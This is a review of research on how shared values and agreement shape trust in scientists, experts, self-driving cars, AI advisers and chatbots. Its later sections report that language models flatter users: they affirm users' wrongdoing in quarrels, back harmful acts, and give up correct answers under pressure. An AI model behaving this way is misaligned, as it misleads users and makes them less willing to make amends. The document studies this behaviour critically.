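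*How Values Guide Trust* (October 2025) reports an experiment on trust in scientific authorities who manage technological risks. The effect it studied was stronger for people with some values concerning science than for people with others. Value similarity could produce this pattern, but so could other differences. For example, people who care strongly about an issue may pay more attention to what an authority does about it. The evidence for similarity would be stronger if two groups with opposing values each trusted the authority that the other distrusted.

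Most people don't know the values of any particular scientist, but they may have an idea of what scientists in general are like. Altenmüller et al. (2024), in *Explaining polarized trust in scientists*, propose that both liberals and conservatives trust scientists according to how well this stereotype matches their own politics. If people picture scientists as liberal, conservatives will tend to trust them less. Education wouldn't necessarily change this, and some research has found that it may even increase conservatives' distrust. Even if the stereotype is accurate about how scientists vote, it could be a very weak cue to how a chemist weighs missing a danger against raising a false alarm.

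### Political allies and coloured shapes

On questions that have nothing to do with values, there is no philosophical case for preferring like-minded people. Sharot and Sunstein (2018), in *Would You Go to a Republican Doctor*, imagine that a friend recommends a dermatologist who trained at the best hospital in the country, then mentions having met her at the Republican convention. Her politics shouldn't affect anyone's opinion of how well she treats skin. They and three colleagues tested whether people can judge someone's skill without being influenced by that person's politics.

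In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to learn by trial and error which coloured shapes were "blaps". The experimenters had chosen the blaps at random, so there was no rule to learn. Between shapes, participants said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that lowering the voting age would get young people interested in politics. After each answer, they saw how one of four other participants had answered, and for shapes they also learned who was right.

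These four sources were really computer programs. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one was right on 80% of the shapes and the other on 50%, no better than guessing. Participants then judged 120 new shapes. For each shape, they chose which of two sources to consult and could then change their answer. They believed that performing better could earn them a larger bonus.

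Each cell below gives the result of the first experiment (97 participants), then that of a slightly modified repetition (101 participants). Participants with no preference would have chosen each source 25% of the time.

| Source | Times chosen | Rated competence at shapes (0 to 100) | Answers changed after the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 33%, 33% | 75, 72 | 62%, 58% |
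| Like-minded, guessing | 30%, 27% | 69, 67 | 57%, 45% |
| Different, accurate | 24%, 23% | 63, 62 | 58%, 52% |
| Different, guessing | 13%, 18% | 56, 58 | 42%, 41% |

In both experiments, participants rated the like-minded source who was guessing as better at shapes than the accurate source who disagreed with them politically. They also consulted the guesser more often, though in the second experiment the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Statistically, the higher competence ratings explained part of the preference for consulting like-minded sources and all of those sources' extra influence on participants' answers.

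The evidence against the guesser was strong. Each participant had seen 20 shape judgments from each source. The accurate source got 16 right and the guesser got 10. If a participant knew that one source was right 80% of the time and the other was guessing, these scores would favour the higher scorer as the accurate one by 4,096 to 1. No reasonable prior belief about people who share one's politics could outweigh that. However, participants couldn't easily keep count because the political statements kept interrupting the shapes.

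Marks and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which participants' good opinion of their political allies extended to the allies' skill. Participants may also have applied a rule of thumb that works well enough in politics, consulting like-minded people, to a task where it makes no sense. In earlier research on financial judgments, people gave others a lot of credit for correct judgments they agreed with and hardly any for correct ones they disagreed with. That tendency can't explain the preference for allies here, because all four sources agreed with the participant on about half the shapes.

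Siegrist and colleagues suggested that people judge someone's performance by values when they don't know that person's record, but these participants had seen the record and still misjudged it.

The experiments probably exaggerate how strongly politics competes with accuracy. The sources differed by 60 percentage points in political agreement but only 30 in accuracy, so the political difference was easier to notice. Participants also had to identify which sources were more similar to them before they could continue to the second stage, and more than a third failed in each experiment. They didn't have to identify which sources were accurate. Accuracy seemed to count for more once participants had consulted a source, since they changed their answers at least as often for the accurate source with different politics as for the like-minded source that was guessing.

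### Matching experts to arguments

Questions about public health fall somewhere between disputed moral questions and questions about coloured shapes. In 2006, American health officials recommended vaccinating girls aged 11 or 12 against the human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Proposals to make the vaccine compulsory for schoolgirls caused a bitter political argument. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values affect beliefs about risk, contrasts this with the response to the vaccine against hepatitis B, which also spreads through sex. Most states had added that vaccine to their childhood schedules without controversy, and over 90% of children were getting it while legislators argued about HPV.

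Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, tested whether the values people attribute to experts contribute to such conflicts. They measured the outlooks of 1,538 American adults on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Some participants gave their opinion of the vaccine straight away, and some first read one argument for vaccinating all girls and one against. Others read the same arguments attributed to two invented experts, each with a photograph and a list of books. One expert had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood*, and another had written *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*.

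The table gives estimated ratings of the vaccine's risk relative to its benefit, on a four-point scale. It compares people who were fairly hierarchical and individualist with people who were fairly egalitarian and communitarian.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments with no named experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
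| Like-minded expert on the side they tended to favour | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Both experts equally close to them in values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Like-minded expert on the side they tended to reject | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

The two groups disagreed more after seeing balanced arguments, and more still when the arguments came from experts with the expected loyalties. When the experts argued the opposite sides, most of the gap disappeared. The arguments were identical throughout, so participants must have been responding to who made them. But these estimates come from a statistical model that accounted for only about 7% of the variation in ratings among people who saw the experts. Values and experts explain the pattern of disagreement much better than they explain any one person's opinion.

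Whether participants were making a mistake is less clear. They knew that both experts taught at major universities and had written on public policy, but knew nothing about their medical knowledge or track records. One expert concluded that universal vaccination would probably do girls more harm than good, which depends on how that expert weighs cancer against side effects. On Wilholt's account, readers have some reason to prefer an expert who weighs these as they do. But most of the questions were about facts, such as whether the vaccine was safe and whether vaccinated girls would have more sex, and an expert's views on manhood are poor evidence about such facts.

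There is also a better reason to listen to a like-minded expert who takes the unexpected side. Suppose conservative experts would oppose a vaccine 95% of the time if it were harmful and 70% of the time if it were safe. A conservative's opposition is then only about 1.4 times as likely if the vaccine is harmful. His support is six times as likely if it is safe, 30% compared with 5%, so it should change a listener's mind much more. (The percentages are invented.)

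An endorsement from someone who shares our values is good evidence only if nothing else explains it. In 2007, Rick Perry, the conservative Republican governor of Texas, ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls, and many people expected conservative opposition to soften. Then news emerged that Merck, which made the vaccine, had contributed to his re-election campaign. The donation might have led him to support the vaccine whether or not it was safe, so his support became much weaker evidence of its safety. The Texas legislature overturned the order.

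Kahan and colleagues advise against arranging for experts to take surprising positions, because people who suspect manipulation may become more convinced of their original view. They suggest finding experts with varied values who sincerely support each side. People then can't choose a side just by following the experts who share their values, so they have more reason to consider the arguments.

Participants in the HPV experiment couldn't compare the experts' qualifications. In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) varied qualifications and opinions separately. According to UC Irvine's *Why we choose the wrong expert on purpose*, 1,776 people read about an invented researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The researcher was either a physician with years of relevant research or a mechanical engineer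 with very little, and was pro-choice, pro-life or silent on the question.

Agreement with the researcher affected trust more than twice as much as credentials did. Participants trusted an engineer who shared their view as much as a physician whose view they didn't know, and the bias was equally strong on both sides of the issue. In an earlier experiment in the same series, however, 498 people trusted experts more for having relevant degrees, experience and recognition from their peers.

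Abortion is partly a moral question, so by Rini's argument participants had some reason to prefer a researcher who shared their view. But they also rated a like-minded researcher's degree as more relevant, and the researcher's experience as more extensive, than the biography justified, in effect treating agreement as a sign of good training as well as good values.

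## Experiments with machines as the trusted party, from 2018

A machine can display values, in the sense that people can infer them from what it does, but it is less clear than with a person whether it has any. Suppose a self-driving car swerves away from five pedestrians and hits one. A witness might conclude that the car's priority is saving the most lives, but the car may only be following its manufacturer's instructions, which may have been written with lawsuits in mind.

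Writing about autonomous weapons in 2018, Heather Roff and David Danks argued that trust depends on people's values, preferences, expectations and beliefs as well as on reliability. A soldier may know that a weapon hits its target 99 times in 100 and still not know whether it will hold fire when a child walks into view. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman adopted this account in *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (2021) and noted that most research on trust in machines had dealt with reliability.

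Also in 2018, Yokoi and Nakayachi's *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust* examined whether people's trust in medical AI depends on it sharing their views about treatment.

### Cars that make the same choice

Yokoi and Nakayachi then studied self-driving cars, using dilemmas similar to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. A utilitarian would divert it to save more lives. A deontologist, as these experiments use the term, condemns deliberately harming someone even for the greater good.

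In *Trust in Autonomous Cars* (2021), Yokoi and Nakayachi told participants about a self-driving car or a human driver that either shared their moral belief or didn't. In the first experiment, with 128 people, sharing a utilitarian belief strongly increased trust in the car. In two further experiments, with 71 and 196 people, they found no statistical evidence that sharing a deontological belief did the same.

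Only some shared values seemed to count, but small experiments often miss real effects. If half of the 71 participants read about a like-minded car, the experiment was more likely than not to miss any effect smaller than about half a standard deviation. In a follow-up article, also called *Trust in autonomous cars* (2021), the two researchers tested 609 people and found that both kinds of similarity had a positive effect. An experiment that size has an even chance of detecting an effect of about a sixth of a standard deviation.

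In the earlier experiments, however, people who preferred the deontological action trusted a car less than a human driver even when the car did what they wanted. Yokoi and Nakayachi wondered whether this was because a car can't sympathise with its potential victims. Someone who refuses to run over a bystander probably couldn't bear to do it, and that feeling would affect their other decisions too. A car could make the same choice without that feeling, so its choice may be a weaker guide to what it would do next.

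### Five agents and a hostage

Mehrotra and colleagues tried to vary similarity more finely. In their study, 89 people, mostly in their twenties, filled in a questionnaire about ten broad values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. The researchers used each person's ranking to create five computer agents. The first promoted the person's two most important values, the second promoted the next two, and so on to the fifth, which promoted the two least important.

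Participants imagined that they were about to rescue a hostage from a building. All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear. Each then added advice meant to express its two values. For example, an agent promoting security and self-direction told the participant to follow protocol and hand the kidnapper to the police, but left the choice of equipment to the participant. After hearing from each agent, participants rated how much they trusted it and how similar its values seemed to their own, using the questionnaire from research on the SVS model.

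Participants gave higher trust ratings to agents that seemed more similar to themselves. Kendall's correlation was 0.46, so ignoring ties, the agent with the higher similarity rating also had the higher trust rating in 73% of pairs. Similarity explained about 31% of the variation in trust (an r-squared of 0.308). Knowing a participant's similarity rating for an agent would reduce the typical error in guessing their trust rating from about 1.2 points to 1.0 on a five-point scale.

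When asked which agent they would take into the building, more than 72% of participants chose the one they had rated highest on similarity and trust. One said the agent "thinks the same way as me", so it would probably back his decisions. Of the 55 who gave reasons, 42% mentioned common values and 23% mentioned balanced advice.

But participants rated the second agent as more similar to them than the first, which was supposed to be the most similar. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore dropped the comparison between the five agents and analysed only the ratings, so their result is a correlation. Perceived similarity may have produced trust, but someone who liked an agent's advice could have rated it highly on both. The analysis also pooled about five sets of ratings from each person, so participants who rated every agent high or every agent low would have made the link look stronger.

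The researchers suspected that the scenario was partly responsible. Among participants who found the second agent more similar, the first agent had most often promoted self-direction, universalism and achievement, while the second had promoted stimulation, benevolence and security. Someone may value independence above security in general but still put security first in a building with traces of gunpowder, as the SVS model would predict.

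Participants may also have read the messages differently than the researchers intended. Telling someone to hand a kidnapper to the police could express concern for security or, equally, respect for authority, which some people value much less.

Designed similarity, the match that a designer builds into an agent, can therefore differ from perceived similarity. To make them coincide, the designer has to measure the user's values, work out which ones the situation makes important and express them in a way that the user interprets correctly. A mistake at any step can make the two differ. In the hostage experiment, participants often felt closer to an agent based on values they ranked lower, so a feeling of similarity is also poor evidence of what the designer intended.

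*Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction* (Li and Xu, 2025) avoided most of these difficulties by showing participants directly how closely their values matched an adviser's. In the second experiment, 116 people filled in a values questionnaire and then saw charts comparing their values with those of two advisers, one similar and one different. Half were told the advisers were AI systems, and half were told they were people. Participants then imagined decisions in finance, healthcare and personnel management and said whose advice they would seek and follow.

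Participants strongly preferred the similar adviser, whether it was human or AI. On questions about values, however, similarity mattered less for AI advisers than for human ones. Li and Xu think that such questions remind people that an AI has no genuine values. That is plausible, but people may instead assume that all AIs give much the same answer to a moral question, which would give them less reason to prefer one over another.

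Participants also preferred the similar adviser on factual questions, as Americans did when they consulted political allies about coloured shapes. But Li and Xu's participants knew almost nothing about the advisers beyond what the chart showed, and they weren't making real decisions. Similarity would probably have less influence on someone who could also see an adviser's record.

### Giving way to a machine

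Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, studied what people did with an AI's advice. Participants had to decide which patient should get a donated kidney. As *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020) points out, many of the things people consider relevant to this choice are ethical rather than medical. One example is whether a patient has children to support. (Language models' own choices differ systematically from people's, according to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025).)

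Some participants received no recommendations, some received them from an AI with values similar to their own, and some from an AI with dissimilar values. The AI with dissimilar values affected decisions more overall. But when participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to change their minds if its values were similar to theirs.

Both results can hold because advice can change a decision only when it conflicts with what the person would otherwise have done:

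share of decisions changed = share in which the AI disagrees × share of those in which the person gives way

A similar AI rarely disagrees with the user, so it has few chances to change a decision.

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, found the same pattern when they varied the errors that machines made. To find out which cases were hard, they first asked 305 people to judge whether defendants would reoffend, whether speed-daters wanted to meet again or whether people in photographs were over 21. They then created decision aids that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. One was wrong where most people were wrong, another was wrong only where most people were right, and a third was wrong at random. Another 596 people answered each question, saw an aid's answer and could then change their own.

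| Aid's errors | Participant first disagreed | Gave way when they disagreed | Answers changed to match the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like people's | 26% | 43% | 11% |
| Random | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| Unlike people's | 57% | 26% | 15% |

Participants also thought the aids with human-like errors were about 6 percentage points more accurate than those with the opposite errors, although they were no more accurate.

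Participants were also more likely to give up a right answer for an aid's wrong one when the aid's errors were human-like. They did so about 34% of the time, compared with 12% when the aid's errors were unlike people's. This makes sense, because an aid that errs on hard questions makes plausible mistakes, whereas a mistake such as taking a grandmother for a teenager is easy to catch. Participants also accepted correct advice more often from the human-like aids (47%, compared with 36%).

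Similar errors aren't the same as similar values, but these results raise the question of whether participants in the kidney experiment deferred to the similar AI because they trusted it more or because they disagreed with it only about close calls.

In an invented example, a man has to decide whether a kidney goes to a parent of two or to a childless patient who would live 0 to 16 years longer with it. He thinks that having two children should count for as much as 8 extra years of life, so he chooses the parent if the difference is less than 8 years. A similar AI chooses the parent if the difference is less than 6 years, and a dissimilar AI ignores children and always chooses the patient who would live longer. The man treats both AIs alike. When either AI's choice differs from his, he switches to it 60% of the time if the difference in years is within 2 years of his 8-year limit, and 20%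 of the time otherwise.

| AI | Disagrees with him | He gives way when they disagree | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 12.5% | 60% | 7.5% |
| Dissimilar | 50% | 30% | 15% |

The example reproduces both main results without any difference in trust. He gives way to the similar AI more often because he disagrees with it only when he is nearly undecided.

This explanation would also fit Narayanan and colleagues' conclusion that participants deferred to the AI because its recommendations displayed similar values, not because participants perceived it as similar. The experiment is therefore good evidence that actual similarity affects reliance on an AI, but not that perceived similarity does. In research on people, by contrast, perceived similarity predicted how much they liked each other better than actual similarity did.

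### Expecting to agree again

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, studied what people infer when a machine agrees with them. In their first study, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom considered dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding and killing everyone in hiding. After giving their own opinion, participants read advice from a human or an AI. They trusted advisers who agreed with them much more, but they trusted an AI less than a human who gave the same advice.

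Participants who agreed with an AI were also less likely to expect to agree with it again than those who agreed with a human. This matters because they trusted advisers more when they expected to keep agreeing with them. In Bayesian terms, they treated agreement with a machine as weaker evidence of shared values. They may have been right, because a program, like the self-driving car, could give the same answer as a person without the feeling that would guide the person's other choices.

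Myers and Everett later tested whether people prefer consistent advisers. They asked 377 people to imagine that a man with a bomb offers to spare an office if an employee called James kills a random colleague. In one version, this would save five others. In a second version, James became Julie, and in a third, about 1,000 people were in danger. Participants saw how four advisers answered:

| Should one employee die? | James, to save 5 | Julie, to save 5 | James, to save 1,000 |
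|---|---|---|---|
| Always for | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always against | No | No | No |
| Responds to the number saved | No | No | Yes |
| Responds to the change of name | No | Yes | No |

Participants most trusted the adviser that always opposed killing, and least trusted the one that changed its answer for Julie. They trusted the first more than the adviser that responded to the number saved, even though they agreed with both about equally, so agreement wasn't the only thing that mattered. People may prefer an adviser whose next answer is easy to predict, even though one reason to rely on someone's values is that good judgment sometimes requires a different answer in a new case.

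Almost half the participants (48.5%) thought the adviser who always favored killing was the most likely to be an AI. If people expect machines to be utilitarian, utilitarians should see machines' values as closer to their own from the start. In line with this, an experiment with 200 people in *Research on the influence and mechanism of human–vehicle moral matching on trust* found that utilitarians trusted autonomous vehicles more than deontologists did.

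People's expectations of machines may also affect which advice they accept. Preliminary results in *Following AI or Humans?* suggest that people override rule-based ethical advice more often when it comes from an AI than from a human, but show no such difference for empathy-based advice. The researchers attribute this to perceived similarity between the adviser and the person deciding. Myers and Everett, by contrast, asked participants how willing they would be to trust an adviser on other issues, but didn't measure whether participants followed its advice.

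### Moral doubts and reliance

*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) measured both trust and reliance. Its 428 participants played drone operators in a simulation. Some had to shoot down a terrorist's drone where it would kill the fewest people. Others had to deliver gas masks to one of three places after an explosion at a chemical factory. One place might offer an 83% chance of saving 34 people, and another a 51% chance of saving 87. The first is more likely to work, but the second would save more people on average (about 44 instead of 28), so people can reasonably disagree about which is better.

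Participants had 30 seconds for each decision. A human expert advised them on four decisions and an AI on four others, and their advice was equally good. Afterwards, participants rated the AI as more capable (5.66, versus 5.15 for the human) but less morally trustworthy (4.46, versus 5.00). In this report's terms, they had more confidence in the AI and more trust in the human.

These averages may understate participants' moral doubts about the AI. Participants could answer that a quality "does not fit" an expert, and the researchers left those answers out of the averages. For a typical moral quality, such as sincerity, about 121 participants gave this answer for the AI and about 45 for the human. Many people evidently thought that a machine can't be sincere, but their view didn't lower the AI's average score.

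Despite these doubts, participants followed the AI's advice about as often as the human's:

| Decision | Followed the human | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 48% |
| Second | 51% | 45% |
| Third | 54% | 61% |
| Fourth | 57% | 62% |

Only the differences in the last two decisions were statistically significant. Averaged over all four decisions, participants followed the human 53% of the time and the AI 54%. Unlike Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, the researchers didn't record what participants wanted to do before they saw the advice, so these percentages include some who would have chosen the recommended option anyway.

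Tolmeijer and colleagues think that participants' belief in the AI's capability outweighed their moral doubts. The TCC model allows for this, but it also predicts that trust matters more than confidence on a moral question. Participants may have seen the decisions as largely technical, since they had to compare probabilities in a hurry, and their opinion of the AI's morals would then have had little effect on whether they took its advice. Either way, the result shows that people can doubt a machine's morality, or deny that it has any, and still rely on it in a matter of life and death.

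Researchers can measure reliance more finely when the stakes are lower. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people in India and the United States write short texts, such as a piece about a favourite food or a request for leave from work. As they typed, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time. Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, which the researchers had compiled from GPT-4o's answers to survey questions on subjects such as religion and family.

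Without the chart, the AI wrote 36% of the average text. Among people who saw the chart before answering any questions about their own values, it wrote 24%. Two other groups answered those questions before seeing the chart, and they didn't rely on the AI significantly less than people without the chart did. One of these groups saw their own answers beside the AI's, but this made no significant difference either. The analysis also seems to have counted each person's two texts as independent, which would make the one clear result look more certain than it is.

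Among all participants who saw a chart, those whose values differed more from the AI's relied on it less. The SVS model would predict this, but most of the AI's suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so any effect would have come from how the researchers described the AI. Nationality might also explain the link. Indian participants let the AI write 44% of their texts and Americans 18%, and the analysis of value differences doesn't appear to have accounted for nationality.

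Accepting a suggestion also saves typing, so someone can let an AI write a third of a note about their favourite food without trusting it.

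## Chatbots that agree with their users

Most people never see a chart of a chatbot's values and must judge them from its answers. Often the first thing they notice is whether it agrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) tested how much this agreement matters by choosing a chatbot's side before anyone spoke to it.

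### Taking the user's side

In a representative sample from the United Kingdom, 1,000 people each spent three to five minutes discussing one of five topics with OpenAI's GPT-5. The topics included higher taxes for the rich, research on animals and whether space exploration is worth the money. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue for or against, and to sound extroverted or introverted, choosing both at random. Participants took a personality test beforehand, rated four statements about the topic before and after the conversation, and rated the chatbot at the end.

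Participants trusted the chatbot more when it argued for what they already believed. An increase of one standard deviation in opinion alignment predicted an increase of 0.218 standard deviations in trust. When the chatbot agreed with them, participants also found it more competent, warmer, more persuasive, more satisfying to talk to and more like themselves.

Matching the chatbot's personality to the user's had no such benefit (−0.069). Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted chatbot about equally, but introverts trusted the introverted one less than extroverts did, perhaps because conversation is hard work when both sides are reserved. On the SVS model, extroversion shouldn't matter here because it is a personality trait rather than a view on how to tax the rich.

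Opinion alignment has a modest effect, accounting for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Perceived value similarity explained about 31% in the hostage experiment, but that figure was only a correlation between participants' own ratings. In the chatbot experiment, the researchers assigned the chatbot's side, so trust can't have influenced which side it took. However, the trust questionnaire measured willingness to rely on an automated system, so the answers probably reflect some confidence as well as trust.

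A shared opinion is also only a proxy for shared values. One person may want to tax the rich because she thinks inequality is unjust, and another because he wants to fund a larger navy. In this experiment, agreement was no evidence of shared values, because the researchers had picked the chatbot's side at random. Participants learned this only after the experiment.

### Feeling persuaded and being persuaded

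Participants rated a chatbot as more persuasive when it agreed with them, but changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed. Opinions moved an average of about 0.2 points towards the chatbot's side on a five-point scale.

Ratings of an argument's persuasiveness and changes in opinion measure different things. Someone who already wants higher taxes on the rich will rate an argument for such taxes as convincing without changing their opinion. These ratings may mostly reflect whether people accept the argument's conclusion.

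It is harder to explain why disagreement moved people more. They may have had more room to move in that direction. Eder and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason, because only 3% of participants started at the end of the scale. But someone who starts at 4 out of 5 can still move only one point up, compared with three down. A chatbot that disagrees is also more likely to say something new. For example, a vegetarian has probably heard most of the case against animal research but less of the case for it.

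Some of the difference may come from drift in people's answers rather than from persuasion. People's answers to the same questions vary a little from one occasion to the next, so those who gave unusually favourable answers the first time will tend to give slightly less favourable ones the second time, even without a conversation in between. Suppose people who start one point above the average drift back by 0.1 points, and every chatbot moves people 0.2 points towards its side. A chatbot arguing against them will then seem to move them by 0.3 points, and one arguing for their view by only 0.1. Eder and colleagues had no group that answered twice without a conversation, so they can't separate drift from persuasion. Their results give no sign that agreement helps a chatbot to change opinions, but they are weaker evidence that disagreement does.

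### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel often want to know whether they behaved badly, and the other party isn't there to object. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared the responses of 11 models with those of people, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. (This seems to be a gap in percentage points, because on one set of questions people's rate was zero, and nothing can be a percentage higher than zero.)

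The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the community's rate of affirmation is zero. The models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases. They also affirmed 47% of statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to work.

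Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an affirming or critical chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of affirmation compared with criticism, in points on seven-point scales.

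| Experiment | Belief they were right | Willingness to make amends | Performance trust | Moral trust | Willingness to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, source label varied | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.68 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.43 | +0.45 | +0.61 |

Performance trust is belief in an adviser's capability and is close to confidence, while moral trust is belief in its integrity and is closer to trust as defined here. In the first and last experiments, affirmation raised performance trust by 6 to 8% and moral trust by 6 to 9%. People evidently concluded that an agreeable adviser had good values and also that it was better at giving advice, much as Byrne's observers thought that like-minded people had performed better.

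The replies also affected what people wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

In the experiment on labels, an AI wrote every reply, but half the participants believed that a person had. The label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. But participants who believed the adviser was human rated it 1.09 points higher on moral trust and 0.56 points higher on performance trust. A notice that advice comes from an AI may therefore lower users' trust in it without making them less susceptible to flattery.

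### Whether agreement gains trust or criticism loses it

Cheng and colleagues did not test neutral replies, partly because people often read them as approval. Affirmation may therefore have raised trust, or criticism may have lowered it. Rosenbaum proposed the second kind of explanation for how people respond to strangers who disagree with them.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of the same model. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and two were told to be more agreeable, either mildly or strongly. Two hundred people each talked with one version about three proposals, such as making a four-day working week standard. The average trust rating on a five-point scale was 3.73 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the ordinary version. Making the ordinary version more agreeable didn't significantly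 increase trust, satisfaction or how respectful people found it.

The ordinary version was itself far from neutral, so this result supports Rosenbaum less than it appears to. On one test, the ordinary version took the user's stated side 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a neutral model. Agreeing with users more often may therefore increase trust only up to a point that ordinary chatbots have already reached.

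The accuracy-first version was the least trusted but the most dependable. When a simulated user kept pressing the models to accept wrong answers, it ended up with the right answer on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most agreeable. Participants didn't see these tests and could judge the accuracy-first version only by its manner and its disagreement, so they weren't knowingly choosing flattery over accuracy.

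In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people to discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more neutral one, which they made by having a model remove any validating language from each reply. Participants felt that the sycophantic one gave much more emotional support and validation (by 0.54 and 0.73 standard deviations), but no more useful information. In another experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that its advice was the most useful. This suggests that agreement itself attracts people, and not just the absence of criticism.

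The effects on quarrels are also less clear when a sycophantic chatbot is compared with a neutral one. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with a neutral one did. Much of the effect in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues may have come from criticism making people readier to apologise. But the experiments measured different outcomes, and someone can feel surer of having been right without blaming anyone else more.

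Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had a dozen conversations with the same chatbot. Those with a sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations and so can't have been learning more about them from one to the next. By the end, they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives (a gap of 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for those with the neutral chatbot). They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70).

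### Friendliness as a cue

Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their versions differed in tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone. Tone can affect perceived similarity too. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly of student age, talk to chatbots about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of the participants, they varied how warm and how competent the chatbot was.

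Going from the least to the most warmth raised perceived similarity by about 1.0 point on a seven-point scale, and doing the same for competence raised it by about 0.8. The ratings were still low, averaging between 2 and 3. The participants hadn't learned what the chatbot valued, and competence in biology is hardly a value anyway. As with Ajzen's account of Byrne's strangers, people seem to feel more similar to someone with qualities they admire. (A chatbot told to be friendly may also agree more, so the effect of warmth could include some effect of agreement.)

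Competence raised trust by 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 for warmth. A person asking about the American Civil War mainly needs a chatbot that knows about it, and "trust" in that setting is mostly confidence.

Friendliness and agreement may partly substitute for each other. In the experiment on tone by Cheng and colleagues, affirmation raised moral trust by 0.61 points when the reply had a plain, machine-like style, but by almost nothing when it was warm and human-like. A friendly manner may already suggest good intentions, so agreement adds little. Neither cue is reliable evidence of shared values, because both are easy to produce. For example, a developer can make a chatbot friendlier by adding a line to its instructions.

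### Advice that moves people away from their first inclination

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report results that look like the opposite of those on quarrels. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, many of which involved real money. In one, participants had $3 and could send some of it to a stranger, who would usually receive double the amount. In others, they estimated a tax bill or divided money between savings and shares. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

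The chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. People who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average without a conversation, and about 0.81 apart with one. Accuracy on problems with a correct answer also improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

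Another version of the chatbot had instructions to help people feel confident about their leaning, and 77% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. People's choices converged no more after talking to it than after no conversation. Sycophancy therefore pushed people back towards their first inclination, but the information in conversations with the ordinary chatbot outweighed that push. Choices converged more when the chatbot mentioned more facts and more opposing considerations.

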